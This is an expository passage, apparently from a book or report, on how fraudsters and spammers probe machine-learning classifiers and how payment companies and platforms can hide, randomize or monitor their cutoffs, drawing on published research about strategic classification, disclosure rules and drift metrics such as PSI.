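Testing is much harder for attackers in payments than in spam, because failed attempts use up stolen cards. Finding 20 words that beat the maximum entropy filter took 4,262 test messages. The same number of test payments would use up more than 2,000 cards if half of the payments got a card blocked. Payment companies may therefore face fewer attempts to map their models in detail, but they are also less able to recover quickly from a successful one.

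Email providers can start retraining as soon as users report a campaign, while a payment company has to wait for disputes. In the earlier example of a new fraud tactic, the invented company approved 12,000 frauds in a week. At that rate, it would approve about 1,700 if it could respond after one day, and 96,000 if the disputes took eight weeks to arrive. Retraining every night would not help during those eight weeks, because the newest labels would describe the old tactics.

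Mistakes are also easier to undo in email than in payments. A person can find a legitimate message in the spam folder and move it to the inbox, which corrects the error and gives the provider a label. When a payment company blocks an honest customer, the customer may shop elsewhere, and the company never learns that the payment was legitimate.

Social media platforms also get fast reports, but these are less reliable evidence than spam reports. Almost nobody wants spam, so a report is good evidence that a message is bad. On social media, a serious violation may go unreported in a group whose members enjoy abusive posts. Opponents of a political post can also report it in large numbers even if it breaks no rule. If a platform trains on those reports without checking them, an organized group can raise the scores of legitimate posts, much as poisoned training mail raised the scores of legitimate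 messages.

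## Hiding, randomizing and moving the cutoff

Gmail's engineers gave up useful corrections from users so that spammers couldn't see how close a message came to the cutoff. Most defenses against probing involve a similar trade, because whatever confuses a prober usually makes the system worse for honest users too. The sacrifice is smallest when the defense only withholds information and largest when it rebuilds the system around signals that are hard to fake.

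### Saying less and answering later

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 20 features plus a constant. A prober who sees exact scores needs only 21 well-chosen tests to work out the 20 weights and the constant. A prober who sees only approvals and refusals needs several tests to find the boundary along each feature. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's experience with abuse, advises operators to give as little feedback as possible and to avoid returning confidence values or detailed error codes.

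Honest customers need some of that detail. A customer who mistyped a postcode can correct it if the shop says the address check failed, but won't know what to fix if the shop only declines the payment. Even an explanation that reveals nothing about the fraud model can help card testers, who want to know which detail they guessed wrong.

Bursztein also recommends delaying feedback as long as possible. In the earlier guessing game, ten questions were enough to find a number between 1 and 1,000, because each question built on the previous answer. If the answers arrive only once a day, the same search takes ten days. A player who asks everything on the first day needs 999 questions, and one who splits the search over two days needs 62. If half of all test payments fail and each failure uses up a stolen card, 999 tests use up about 500 cards, compared with five for ten tests.

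A shop has to accept or decline an order at the checkout, but it can still cancel a suspicious order before shipping it. An honest customer whose order is cancelled by mistake loses a day as well as the order. A platform can also group its responses, for example by disabling all the accounts it caught in a month on the same day, so that their owners can't tell which action led to detection. Until that day, the accounts can go on harming other users.

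Facebook went further and hid some responses altogether. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software that protected the site, which checked 25 billion actions a day. A suspected phishing account could still see the messages it had sent, but the intended victims could not. The aim was to keep attackers from noticing that an attack had stopped working. If such a system suspects an honest user by mistake, that user keeps writing to friends who can't see the messages and doesn't know there is a decision to appeal.

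### Limiting attempts

A rate limit on each account or internet address slows a prober down. In the spam experiment described earlier, finding 20 words that beat a filter took 4,262 test messages. With a limit of 100 messages a day per account, a prober would need 43 days using one account but only one day using 43 accounts.

Attackers have long gotten around the limits this way. Stein and colleagues list evading limits among the main reasons for creating fake accounts on Facebook. By 2018, Bursztein was calling the widespread use of rate limits a major cause of the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

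Attackers can also get past puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups and posts by having people solve them. Facebook's engineers watched a malicious program called Koobface pass the puzzles on to the owners of infected computers, with a warning that the machine would shut down unless they solved them. Koobface solved about as many as people normally do.

A limit works better if it counts something that attackers can't easily get more of, such as bank cards or delivery addresses. But honest people who share what it counts can reach the limit too. For example, 200 people in an office who use one internet address can reach a limit designed for a household. No limit helps if attackers can test somewhere else. Bursztein describes underground services that check malicious files against every antivirus program before anyone sends them.

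### Drawing the cutoff at random

A secret cutoff can leak, but a random cutoff can work even if the attacker knows exactly how the company draws it. Suppose bolder frauds earn more, so a fraudster's gain is proportional to the payment's score, and a blocked payment costs the fraudster nothing. Against a known cutoff of 0.80, the fraudster does best with a payment that scores just under 0.80.

Now suppose the company draws a new cutoff for each payment, with all values between 0.60 and 1.00 equally likely. A fraud with a score s in that range gets through if the cutoff lands above s, which happens with probability (1 − s) / 0.40. The fraudster can therefore expect to gain

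expected gain = s × (1 − s) / 0.40

| Score of the fraud | Gain, known cutoff of 0.80 | Chance of passing a random cutoff | Expected gain, random cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 75% | 0.525 |
| Just under 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 25% | 0.225 |

The fraudster's best choice is now 0.60, which always gets through, so the gain falls by a quarter. A fixed cutoff of 0.60 would reduce the gain equally, but it would block every legitimate payment scored between 0.60 and 0.80, none of which the fixed cutoff of 0.80 blocked. The random cutoff blocks a quarter of these payments if the scores are spread evenly, ranging from almost none near 0.60 to about half near 0.80.

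With a random cutoff, the company also automatically blocks less fraud from people who haven't adapted. In an ordinary week, about 2,500 of the 6,990 payments it now blocks would fall below the random cutoff, and more than 2,000 of those are fraud. All of these payments would go to reviewers, whose queue would grow by about 8%. A company without reviewers would let them through.

Randomizing the lower cutoff is cheaper, because an unlucky draw makes an honest customer wait for a reviewer instead of costing the company the sale. If the company draws its lower cutoff from between 0.015 and 0.025, a fraudster who aims for 0.0195 has a 45% chance of review, compared with none when the cutoff is fixed at 0.02. The number of reviews hardly changes, because the extra reviews below 0.02 are roughly offset by payments just above it that now skip review.

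All these figures are for a single attempt. If blocked payments have no consequences for the fraudster, they can keep submitting a payment scored 0.90 until it gets through, which takes four tries on average. If each failure uses up a card, those four tries use up three cards, and a score of 0.60 is again the better choice. Drawing one cutoff for the whole day doesn't help, because five tests in the morning narrow it down to a range about 0.01 wide, which the fraudster can exploit until midnight. The company can instead draw one cutoff per card or account and keep it, so that a retry gets the same result. A fraudster then needs a new card or account for every new draw.

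Adding random noise to the scores while keeping the cutoff fixed is even weaker if the prober can repeat a test, because averaging the results reduces the noise. If each displayed score has a typical random error of 0.05, the average of 25 scores for the same case has a typical error of only 0.01.

### What game theory adds

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither the attacker nor the defender would want to change alone. Their attacker chooses an attack v and receives

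payoff = R(v) − c if caught, or R(v) if not

where R(v) is the reward from the attack and c is the cost of getting caught. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also pays for false alarms. In most cases of interest, the defender has to randomize, because an attacker who knows a fixed rule can avoid it completely.

They also found that the defender only needs to choose randomly among cutoffs on the attacker's reward, so a payment company would draw a random limit on something like the resale value of an order. The chance of catching an attack should rise with the reward just fast enough to cancel the extra gain. In one example, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times, gains 1 from each hit, and loses 120 if caught. The chance of getting caught then rises by 1/120 with each extra hit over the range where the defender randomizes the cutoff. If it rose more slowly, the attacker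 would always add another hit.

The attacker's best reply is to copy only those ordinary users whose behavior would bring the attacker the highest rewards. Fraudsters who did this would not bunch at a single score.

Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. This assumption fits a malicious app that earns money until the store removes it. They acknowledge that it does not fit spam, because a message in the spam folder earns nothing. A payment blocked at the checkout also earns the attacker nothing. Their game also has only one round, and both sides know all the costs.

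Randomizing between whole models gives less protection than it might seem to. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (2014), Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender with two classifiers and an attacker who learns from past decisions. Against a targeted attack, in which the attacker crafts one case to get past a particular classifier, the defender should use each classifier half the time, even if one is more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability

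1 − Δ / 2

where Δ is the share of cases on which the classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of cases, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time. Two accurate classifiers have to agree on most cases, so the better they are, the less the defender gains by switching between them.

The defender should usually use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which alter many cases without aiming at any one of them. Vorobeychik and Li place most spam nearer the indiscriminate end of the range and personally targeted phishing nearer the targeted end. They trained pairs of spam filters on email from the company Enron, giving each filter in a pair half of the features. Switching between the two filters at random made the pair harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the training data grew and the filters became more alike. A platform with plenty of data should therefore expect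 little from random switching unless its models use substantially different information.

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) let both sides randomize during training. The learner chooses a distribution of classifiers, and a simulated attacker chooses a distribution of changes to the bad cases. The researchers measured how many attacks each classifier caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate cases. As the attacker made larger changes to spam and malicious PDF files, the new method kept catching attacks for longer than a standard classifier. On the PDF files, it caught slightly fewer attacks than the standard classifier when nobody was trying to evade detection.

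Randomness may not have caused the improvement. An older method without random strategies, InvarSVM, was also much more robust than the standard classifier on both tasks. The researchers attribute the spam result to both methods spreading weight more evenly across words, so that a spammer had to change more of them. The researchers also gave the test attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of hiding a random draw.

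### Changing the system and choosing costly features

An operator can also make a prober's findings obsolete. Stein and colleagues describe a cycle in which attackers strike, the platform detects and blocks the attack, and the attackers notice and change their methods. Facebook tried to shorten the parts of the cycle in which attackers had the advantage and lengthen the others. Its engineers could load new models and rules without a restart, and some counts the models used were up to date within 15 milliseconds.

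Speed mattered because attacks grew quickly. In one phishing campaign, each stolen account sent messages that captured more accounts, and the system didn't detect the campaign until the eighth hour. The engineers preferred to act today with a false-positive rate of 2%, while an attack affected 1,000 users, than to wait until tomorrow for a rate of 1%, when it might affect 100,000. This speed harms honest users because hastily built models make more mistakes. It also makes their treatment less consistent, since a post that was acceptable on Monday may be removed on Tuesday.

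Frequent changes help only if they move the boundary that attackers have found. If a retrained model gives nearly the same scores, what attackers learned about the old one still works. Moving the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.78 catches frauds that score just below the old cutoff, but fraudsters who expect such moves will keep their scores further below it. This still benefits the company, because staying further below the cutoff forces them into less profitable frauds.

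The most lasting defense is to rely on features that attackers can't easily change. When phishers disguised the wording of their messages, Facebook relied more on user reports and on the internet addresses the messages came from. The phishers then had to route their attacks through hijacked computers and proxy networks around the world, which was harder than rewording a message.

Honest people can find such features hard to change too. A new customer has no purchase history, and a traveler logs in from an unfamiliar country. Someone who has just moved may look as suspicious as a thief using a new delivery address. Relying on these features therefore shifts some mistakes onto newcomers and people whose lives have changed, even if the overall error rate falls.

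### When honest applicants respond too

Secrecy looks less attractive when people change their features to get a better decision, whether or not they deserve it. Research on strategic classification studies this setting. Many loan applicants, for example, try to improve their credit scores, whereas few shoppers plan a purchase around a fraud model.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a lender that expects applicants to improve their figures and sets a stricter rule to compensate. Qualified applicants can still pass if they know what to improve. If the lender keeps the rule secret, they have to guess it from the results of people they know, and some fall short. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as

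price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a published rule

The paper used 20,222 loan applications to the lending site Prosper to simulate how applicants would respond to a secret rule. Secrecy lowered the rule's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, the lender rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a published rule.

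One simulated applicant would have received a loan if she had changed nothing. Most of her contacts on the site had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was refused. People with few contacts generally did worse. These results depend on the lender choosing a rule as if applicants will know it, then hiding it from them. The study also labeled people "creditworthy" based on Prosper's own risk scores, not on whether they repaid. In some other examples, secrecy reduced errors.

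*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of past rules because they can't see the current one. Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1 / (1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules, or by ten when γ is 0.9. An operator who frequently changes a secret rule may therefore confuse honest applicants as much as cheats.

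A lender could publish only a range for its cutoff. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that applicants are cautious and make an effort only if it would satisfy every rule the lender might use. Under that assumption, uncertainty about the cutoff alone has a limited effect. Uncertainty about the weights can make decisions more accurate, because it discourages some unqualified applicants from trying. But adding possible alternatives to a given rule never reduces the effort qualified applicants need to be sure of passing, and often increases it.

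Randomness can also discourage gaming. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of all applicants are qualified, and the rest can fake the evidence by giving up half of what approval is worth to them. Any fixed rule is right only half the time, because approving everyone who looks qualified leads all the others to fake the evidence, and ignoring the evidence means treating everyone alike.

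The lender does better by approving everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't. Faking now raises an applicant's chance from 50% to 100%, which is only worth as much as faking costs, so nobody has a reason to fake. The decisions are right 75% of the time. This is the best case for randomness. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one. This follows because a fixed rule is a random rule that always makes the same draw.

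This arrangement is hard to sustain, however. Once nobody is faking, the lender can see who is qualified and is tempted to reject everyone else. Applicants who expect this will start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that in their model every random rule that beats the best fixed one creates this temptation. It also matters whether people see the random draw before they respond, and *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) treats the two cases separately. People who see the draw first can respond to the rule it selects as they would to any fixed rule.

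Braverman and Garg suggest giving the decision-maker less precise information instead. In some of their examples, this makes decisions more accurate and fairer to a minority group that finds faking easier or harder than others do. Limiting the information is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can more easily restrict the data a lender sees than check that the lender is randomizing as promised.

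### Secrecy and the duty to give reasons

Operators who defend secrecy argue that attackers constantly adjust their methods and will use any detail they get. Bursztein and the Facebook engineers both want to minimize feedback to attackers. Companies also say their models are trade secrets, which competitors could copy without paying for the research.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that gaming can waste effort and win some people approvals they don't deserve. But they don't count it as gaming when someone uses knowledge of the rule to become a better borrower or avoid an unjustified refusal. They also argue that a company can use secrecy to hide bias or poor performance, so it should not decide alone what to disclose.

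They propose disclosing error rates and the distribution of decisions across social groups first, because these reveal almost nothing that a cheat could use. Large differences between groups would create a presumption that the company should disclose more, which it could try to rebut. Regulators could receive details that applicants and competitors don't. However, a payment company can't report its error rates reliably until it can measure how many of its blocks are mistaken.

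In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses a credit application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't say only that the applicant's score was too low, but it doesn't have to publish its scoring weights or cutoff. The rule generally doesn't cover a single card purchase that a bank declines, so banks can keep more about their fraud systems secret than about their credit models.

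A random cutoff makes this duty hard to meet. If two applicants have identical records and only one gets a loan, the real reason for the refusal is the random draw, not anything the rejected applicant could improve. Braverman and Garg note that the law may also require equal outcomes for people with identical features. Randomizing which applications go to a human reviewer avoids much of this problem, as long as the reviewers judge every application by the same standard.

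The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to tell users why they removed a post or made it less visible. The platform must send this statement of reasons no later than the moment the restriction begins, and the statement must cover any use of automation. For most posts, this rules out the silent and delayed responses that Facebook's engineers described in 2011. The act makes an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, so platforms can still restrict spam without telling the spammer. But a platform will apply the exception to whatever it believes is spam, so an honest user whose post it misjudges may never receive an explanation.

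## Monitoring scores before outcomes are known

Hiding or moving a cutoff can slow fraudsters down, but the payment company also has to notice when a cutoff stops working. Confirmed frauds are the surest evidence, but they often take one to six months to arrive, according to *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, a 2025 Mastercard study by Sethi, Gupta and colleagues. Until then, the company has only the payments and their scores. It can detect many problems early from these, but some of the most expensive ones don't show up in them.

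### What to watch each day

The company should start by monitoring the data fields that the model uses. If a software update stops a shop from sending delivery addresses, the model may misjudge every order from that shop. A daily count of missing and unfamiliar values in each field will usually catch such a fault.

The company can also count payments that are unlike any in its past data. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) describes a method that sorts normal cases into clusters and reports the share of recent cases more than three standard deviations from the nearest cluster. If 10% of recent payments match no known pattern, an engineer can examine those payments. But the method misses moderately unusual cases. In a set of mammography records, the median anomaly was 3.1 standard deviations from the nearest cluster, so a limit of three would have missed almost half of them.

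*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes SAMM, a system from the fraud-detection company Feedzai that compares the scores from roughly the last half day with those from the three days before. When the difference is unusually large, SAMM trains a small model to tell the two periods apart. An analyst can see what changed from the features this model relies on. The researchers ran SAMM on more than 22 million online transactions and sent 100 of its reports to fraud experts, who found that it detected useful events.

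The company should also track the share of payments that land in each band, because these shares determine how many payments it blocks, reviews and approves. It should repeat all these checks within segments, such as countries or payment methods, because opposite changes can cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from lending in which two characteristics of the applicants change at once, one raising their predicted risk and the other lowering it. The average predicted risk hardly changes, so an analyst who checks only the average will wrongly conclude that the applicants haven't changed.

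### Three measures of change

Banks usually summarize a change in scores with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the scores into groups, finds the share of cases in each group in the old and new periods, and calculates

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

PSI is zero if each group's share is the same in both periods, and it grows as the differences increase. It becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period but not in the other.

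The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new scores. For each possible score, the analyst compares the shares of old and new cases at or below it. If 90% of old payments but 85% of new ones score 0.01 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other score, the distance is 0.05.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both periods with their average. If m is the average of a group's old and new shares, then

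divergence = ½ Σ old share × ln(old share / m) + ½ Σ new share × ln(new share / m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap, and it stays finite when a group is empty. Pinto and colleagues use it in SAMM, but they found that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and two other measures gave similar signals with different amounts of noise.

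### Where the PSI alarm levels come from

Many banks treat a population stability index (PSI) under 0.10 as a sign of stability and one over 0.25 as a sign of serious change. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these levels to a 1994 book by Lewis in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. In Lewis's example, the lender should investigate a value between 0.10 and 0.25 and may have to rebuild its model if the value is above 0.25. Lewis did not derive the levels from a statistical test or link them to a particular size of change. Yurdakul (2018) objects in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use these levels without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

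Fixed levels work badly in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated portfolios of borrowers in ten equal groups, with no change in the population. PSI still reached 0.25 in 24% of the simulations with 50 borrowers and in 0.9% with 100. They also criticize the 0.25 level because it rarely triggers a rebuild in larger samples when the true PSI is 0.1. This objection is weaker, because Lewis's rule calls for at most an investigation at 0.1.

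Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because in large samples they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. With a million payments in three bands, a standard 5% test would flag a PSI as small as 0.000006. Both groups of researchers therefore recommend deciding in advance how much change is tolerable, then testing whether the actual change exceeds that amount.

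PSI also does not account for which groups are risky. Folpmers's *Probability of Default: Pros and Cons of the Population Stability Index* gives an example in which borrowers moving into the two riskiest grades add less to the index than borrowers leaving the two safest.

### A fall in fraud that PSI misses

This weakness matters a lot when one of the groups is a small automatic band. In the earlier example, fraud falls from 1% to 0.3% of the company's payments, and the precision of automatic blocking drops from 85.8% to 64.4%.

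| Band | Payments, fraud at 1% | Payments, fraud at 0.3% | Change in volume | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 6,990 | 2,797 | −60.0% | 0.00384 |
| Reviewed | 30,710 | 29,513 | −3.9% | 0.00005 |
| Approved | 962,300 | 967,690 | +0.6% | 0.00003 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.0039 |

PSI is about 0.004, one twenty-fifth of the lower alarm level. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance over the three bands is 0.005 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0005, which are also too small to attract attention. PSI is still about 0.004 when calculated over the six score ranges from the reliability table instead of the three bands. Ten groups of equal size, a common choice in banking, would make it even smaller, because each group would contain 100,000 payments and the blocked ones would be only a small part of the top group.

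PSI stays low because it weights each group by the change in its share of all payments, and blocked payments make up only 0.7% of the total. Even if a fault cut blocked payments to ten a week, PSI would reach only about 0.05.

The company can detect the change immediately by counting blocked payments. It normally blocks about 1,000 a day, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 10%. When fraud falls, it blocks about 400. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss a measure that detects such changes across any number of groups. It is the largest relative change in any group's share, which is 0.60 here. They warn that this measure is too sensitive to changes in very small groups, so the company should not apply it to a segment with only 20 blocked payments a week.

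The count may have fallen because fraudsters left or because they learned to score below 0.80. Comparing base-rate estimates from the different bands, as described earlier, can help distinguish between these explanations.

### Estimating accuracy from the scores

Several methods try to estimate a model's error rate directly. The simplest, average confidence, takes the model's average confidence in its decisions as an estimate of its accuracy. If the average is 0.97, the estimated error rate is 3%.

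Confidence-based performance estimation, part of the open-source library NannyML, estimates each type of error separately. It adds up the expected errors introduced earlier, which are 1 − score for each blocked payment and the score for each approved one. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes the method.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence for estimating a model's error rate on new cases before their outcomes are known. The analyst measures the model's error rate on labeled past cases, say 10%, and finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below. If 16% of new cases fall below the same level, the estimated error rate for them is 16%. The method requires the share of cases below that level to keep matching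 the share of errors, but it doesn't require confidence to equal the true chance of being right.

The company should estimate accuracy separately for blocks and approvals, just as it should when measuring accuracy. When fraud falls to 0.3%, the combined accuracy of all automatic decisions rises from 99.69% to 99.84%, but the share of blocked payments that are legitimate also rises, from 14% to 36%.

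Even separate estimates can fail here. The 2,797 blocked payments still have an average score of about 0.85, so confidence-based performance estimation gives a precision of 85%. Average thresholded confidence, fitted to blocked payments, does no better, estimating an error rate of about 15%. If the company first corrects the scores for the new base rate, the average falls to 0.64 and the estimate is right. But the company can make that correction only if it knows that the change was label shift.

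### How accurate the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared estimated and true accuracy on a wide range of image and text datasets. After calibration on the original data, average confidence differed from true accuracy by 6.0 percentage points on new photographs of familiar objects from the ImageNet collection, and the best version of their method differed by 0.8. For a model classifying online comments as toxic or not, the errors were 11.0 and 7.1 points.

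Both methods did much worse on kinds of cases missing from the training data. In one set of tests, a model had to recognize broad categories of living things, some represented by subgroups it had never seen. The average confidence method was off by an average of 26.1 points, and the newer method by 11.4. A new type of fraud would also be missing from the training data.

Most of these errors overestimate performance. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes why average confidence does this after a shift. The measure does not account for whether the model now assigns too many cases to one class. If a detector classifies targets as background noise with high confidence, its average confidence stays high.

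Measuring how far new cases are from past ones can correct part of this bias. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) use the model's internal representations to identify each new case's 25 nearest neighbors in the training data. If the average distance to these neighbors is greater than for 99% of past validation cases, they count the new case as an error, however confident the model is. Across 13 image tasks, adding this check to average thresholded confidence typically reduced the estimation error by 30%.

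Estimates of precision are much less reliable than estimates of accuracy. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class and averages several estimators. They tested it on three image tasks with 197 kinds of shift, including photographs of skin lesions from other hospitals. Its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method, while its precision estimates were off by 24.1 points, compared with 27.3.

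A payment company needs to know the precision of its blocks to judge them, but an error of 24 points is larger than the 21.4-point fall, from 85.8% to 64.4%, that the company is trying to detect. Precision may be even harder to estimate for fraud. Li and colleagues advise against relying on the estimate when the class of interest is very rare or its share has changed, and recommend confirming it with a modest labeled sample in those cases.

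### Predicting errors with a second model

PRODEM, the system in the Mastercard study, instead adds a second model that learns to predict when the fraud model will be wrong. The fraud model has to answer quickly and be easy to explain, but the second model doesn't decide any payments, so it can be larger and slower.

Sethi, Gupta and colleagues tested PRODEM on two datasets from a payment network, one with over three million card transactions a month and the other with about five million card accounts. They trained the fraud model on two months of data and the second model on the third month, then followed both for six more months. PRODEM raised an alarm if the estimated number of false positives rose more than 25% above its baseline or the estimated share of fraud value caught fell more than 25% below its baseline. It also had an alarm for the ratio of false to correct detections.

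On the transactions, 66% of the errors that the second model predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors. The corresponding figures for the best monitor based on the fraud model's own confidence were 51% and 48%. PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth month on both datasets, while monitors based on confidence or on changes in the data raised theirs in the fifth or sixth. By the sixth month, false positives had risen by 201% on the transactions and 173% on the accounts, while PRODEM had estimated 170% and 144%.

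PRODEM was less accurate about missed fraud. On the transactions, it estimated a 34% fall in the share of fraud value caught, but the actual fall was 56%. On the accounts, it estimated a fall of 51%, but the actual fall was 32%. The published formula for this estimate is also a problem because it divides by the value of all actual frauds, which nobody knows until the labels arrive.

A month's extra warning would be valuable to a payment company. But the evidence comes from one decline in each of two private datasets, and the study doesn't report how often PRODEM raises an alarm when the fraud model is working normally.

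### What no label-free method can detect

Suppose a social media platform bans advertisements for a certain diet pill on Monday. Monday's advertisements are identical to Sunday's, so they get the same scores. Every advertisement for the pill that the platform approves on Monday is now an error, but PSI is zero, the number of advertisements in each score band is normal, and any estimate based on the scores is unchanged. Only labels assigned under the new policy can reveal the errors, because the ban changed the correct decision without changing the advertisements' features.

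The platform knows that it changed its rules, but a payment company gets no notice when criminals take over old accounts and use them exactly as their owners did.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Without restrictions on the model, working out its accuracy from unlabeled cases requires assuming enough about the change to determine how likely each kind of case is to be bad. Covariate shift and label shift are both strong enough assumptions, but the same scores can be consistent with either. In the earlier week with an average score of 0.62%, the true fraud rate was 0.3% under label shift and 0.62% under covariate shift, so no method could get the right answer in both cases from the same scores.

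Each method therefore depends on something staying the same, and fraudsters can often change it.

| Method | What it assumes | How fraudsters can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| PSI, other distances and band counts | Harmful changes alter the distribution of scores or inputs | Keep the number of cases in each group about the same |
| Average confidence and confidence-based performance estimation | Scores are calibrated on current cases | Find frauds that the model confidently scores as safe |
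| Average thresholded confidence | The share of low-confidence cases still matches the share of errors | Shift the errors to high-confidence cases |
| Distance from past cases | Unreliable cases look unusual | Copy ordinary customers |
| A second model that predicts errors | New errors resemble past ones | Use a tactic that was absent when the second model learned |

If fraudsters find a way to get a predicted fraud probability of 0.001, then 10,000 new frauds add only ten to the expected number of missed frauds. They also raise the model's average confidence, so its estimated accuracy rises while losses grow.

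Score monitoring failed even more clearly in the earlier week, when fraud doubled and a new tactic got most of it approved. PSI over the three bands was 0.000003, too low to trigger even the oversensitive 5% test. Scores in the approved band still implied a fraud rate of about 0.2%, but the real rate was 1.2%.

### Drift that the overall alarm missed

A harmful change can also be too narrow to show up in an overall measure. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) built several monitors for a model that detects toxic comments. They trained the model on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments on news articles, and tested it on comments from 2017. The overall monitor compared short sequences of letters using the Jensen-Shannon distance, usually defined as the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

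| Monitor | Change | Alarm level | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of all comments | 0.0775 | 0.30 | No |
| Share of comments attacking people's identity | +3.25 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | +1.23 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Average toxicity score | −0.0007 | 0.03 | No |
| Average uncertainty of the model | +0.0065 | 0.03 | No |

Attacks on people's race, religion or other identity had become more common, and the model was missing more toxic comments. But the overall wording of comments had changed little, and the share the model flagged had fallen by only 0.1 points, so tracking the wording or counting flagged comments would not have revealed the problem.

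Both alarms that went off needed labels. One used people's ratings of whether each comment attacked someone's identity, and the other required knowing which comments were really toxic. None of the monitors based only on the text or the scores detected the change. An operator that wants this protection has to pay people to label some recent posts for the harms it cares about most.

Score-based monitors did detect a larger shift. When Xin and colleagues applied a similar model to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, the average toxicity score rose by 0.14 and uncertainty by 0.22, both far above their alarm levels. The overall distance was 0.28, just under its alarm level of 0.30, so a slightly lower level would have caught the shift too. The researchers describe their alarm levels as choices about how much risk to tolerate, not constants for others to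 copy.

### False alarms and seasonal patterns

DriftGuard updates its model if any monitor exceeds its limit. This rule catches more problems than waiting for several monitors to agree, but it also adds up their false alarms. Suppose the payment company checks five measures in each of 20 segments every day, and each of the 100 monitors has a 1% chance of a false alarm. It should expect one false alarm a day. If the monitors are independent, the chance of at least one is

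1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Staff who investigate a false alarm most days will soon start to ignore the alarms. To prevent this, the company can first decide how many false alarms it has time to investigate. If that is two a week, each monitor can have a false alarm about once a year. The company can then replay last year's data, leaving out the weeks with known problems, and set each limit to give about that rate. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, do something similar for classifiers that screen language model output, using traffic without drift to set alarm levels that meet a false-alarm allowance fixed in advance.

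Stricter limits delay real alarms. Sandoval and Topcu mixed ten unfamiliar categories of content, one at a time, into normal traffic at a slowly rising rate. Their monitor detected all ten, but typically only when the new content had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 of the added items had arrived. That delay may be acceptable for a chatbot, but an attack that made up 11.5% of the payment company's traffic would be more than ten times its usual volume of fraud.

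Many false alarms occur because people shop differently at night, at weekends and before holidays. A monitor that compares Monday with the weekend, for example, may go off every week. Pinto and colleagues suggest comparing each period with the same hours on earlier days. For a weekly pattern, the company would compare Monday morning with previous Monday mornings. It should compare the share of payments in each score band instead of the number, since a sale can double the number in every band.

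But removing seasonal patterns can hide real problems. If fraud rises every December, a comparison with last December will look normal even though the error rate among approved payments has risen. The company still needs to adjust its cutoffs for an expected change.

Recent reference periods can also hide slow drift. If the share of blocked payments falls by 3% every week, no week looks alarming compared with the one before, but the share falls by 60% over 30 weeks. The company should compare each week both with recent weeks and with the period it used to set its cutoffs.

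### What each alarm should trigger

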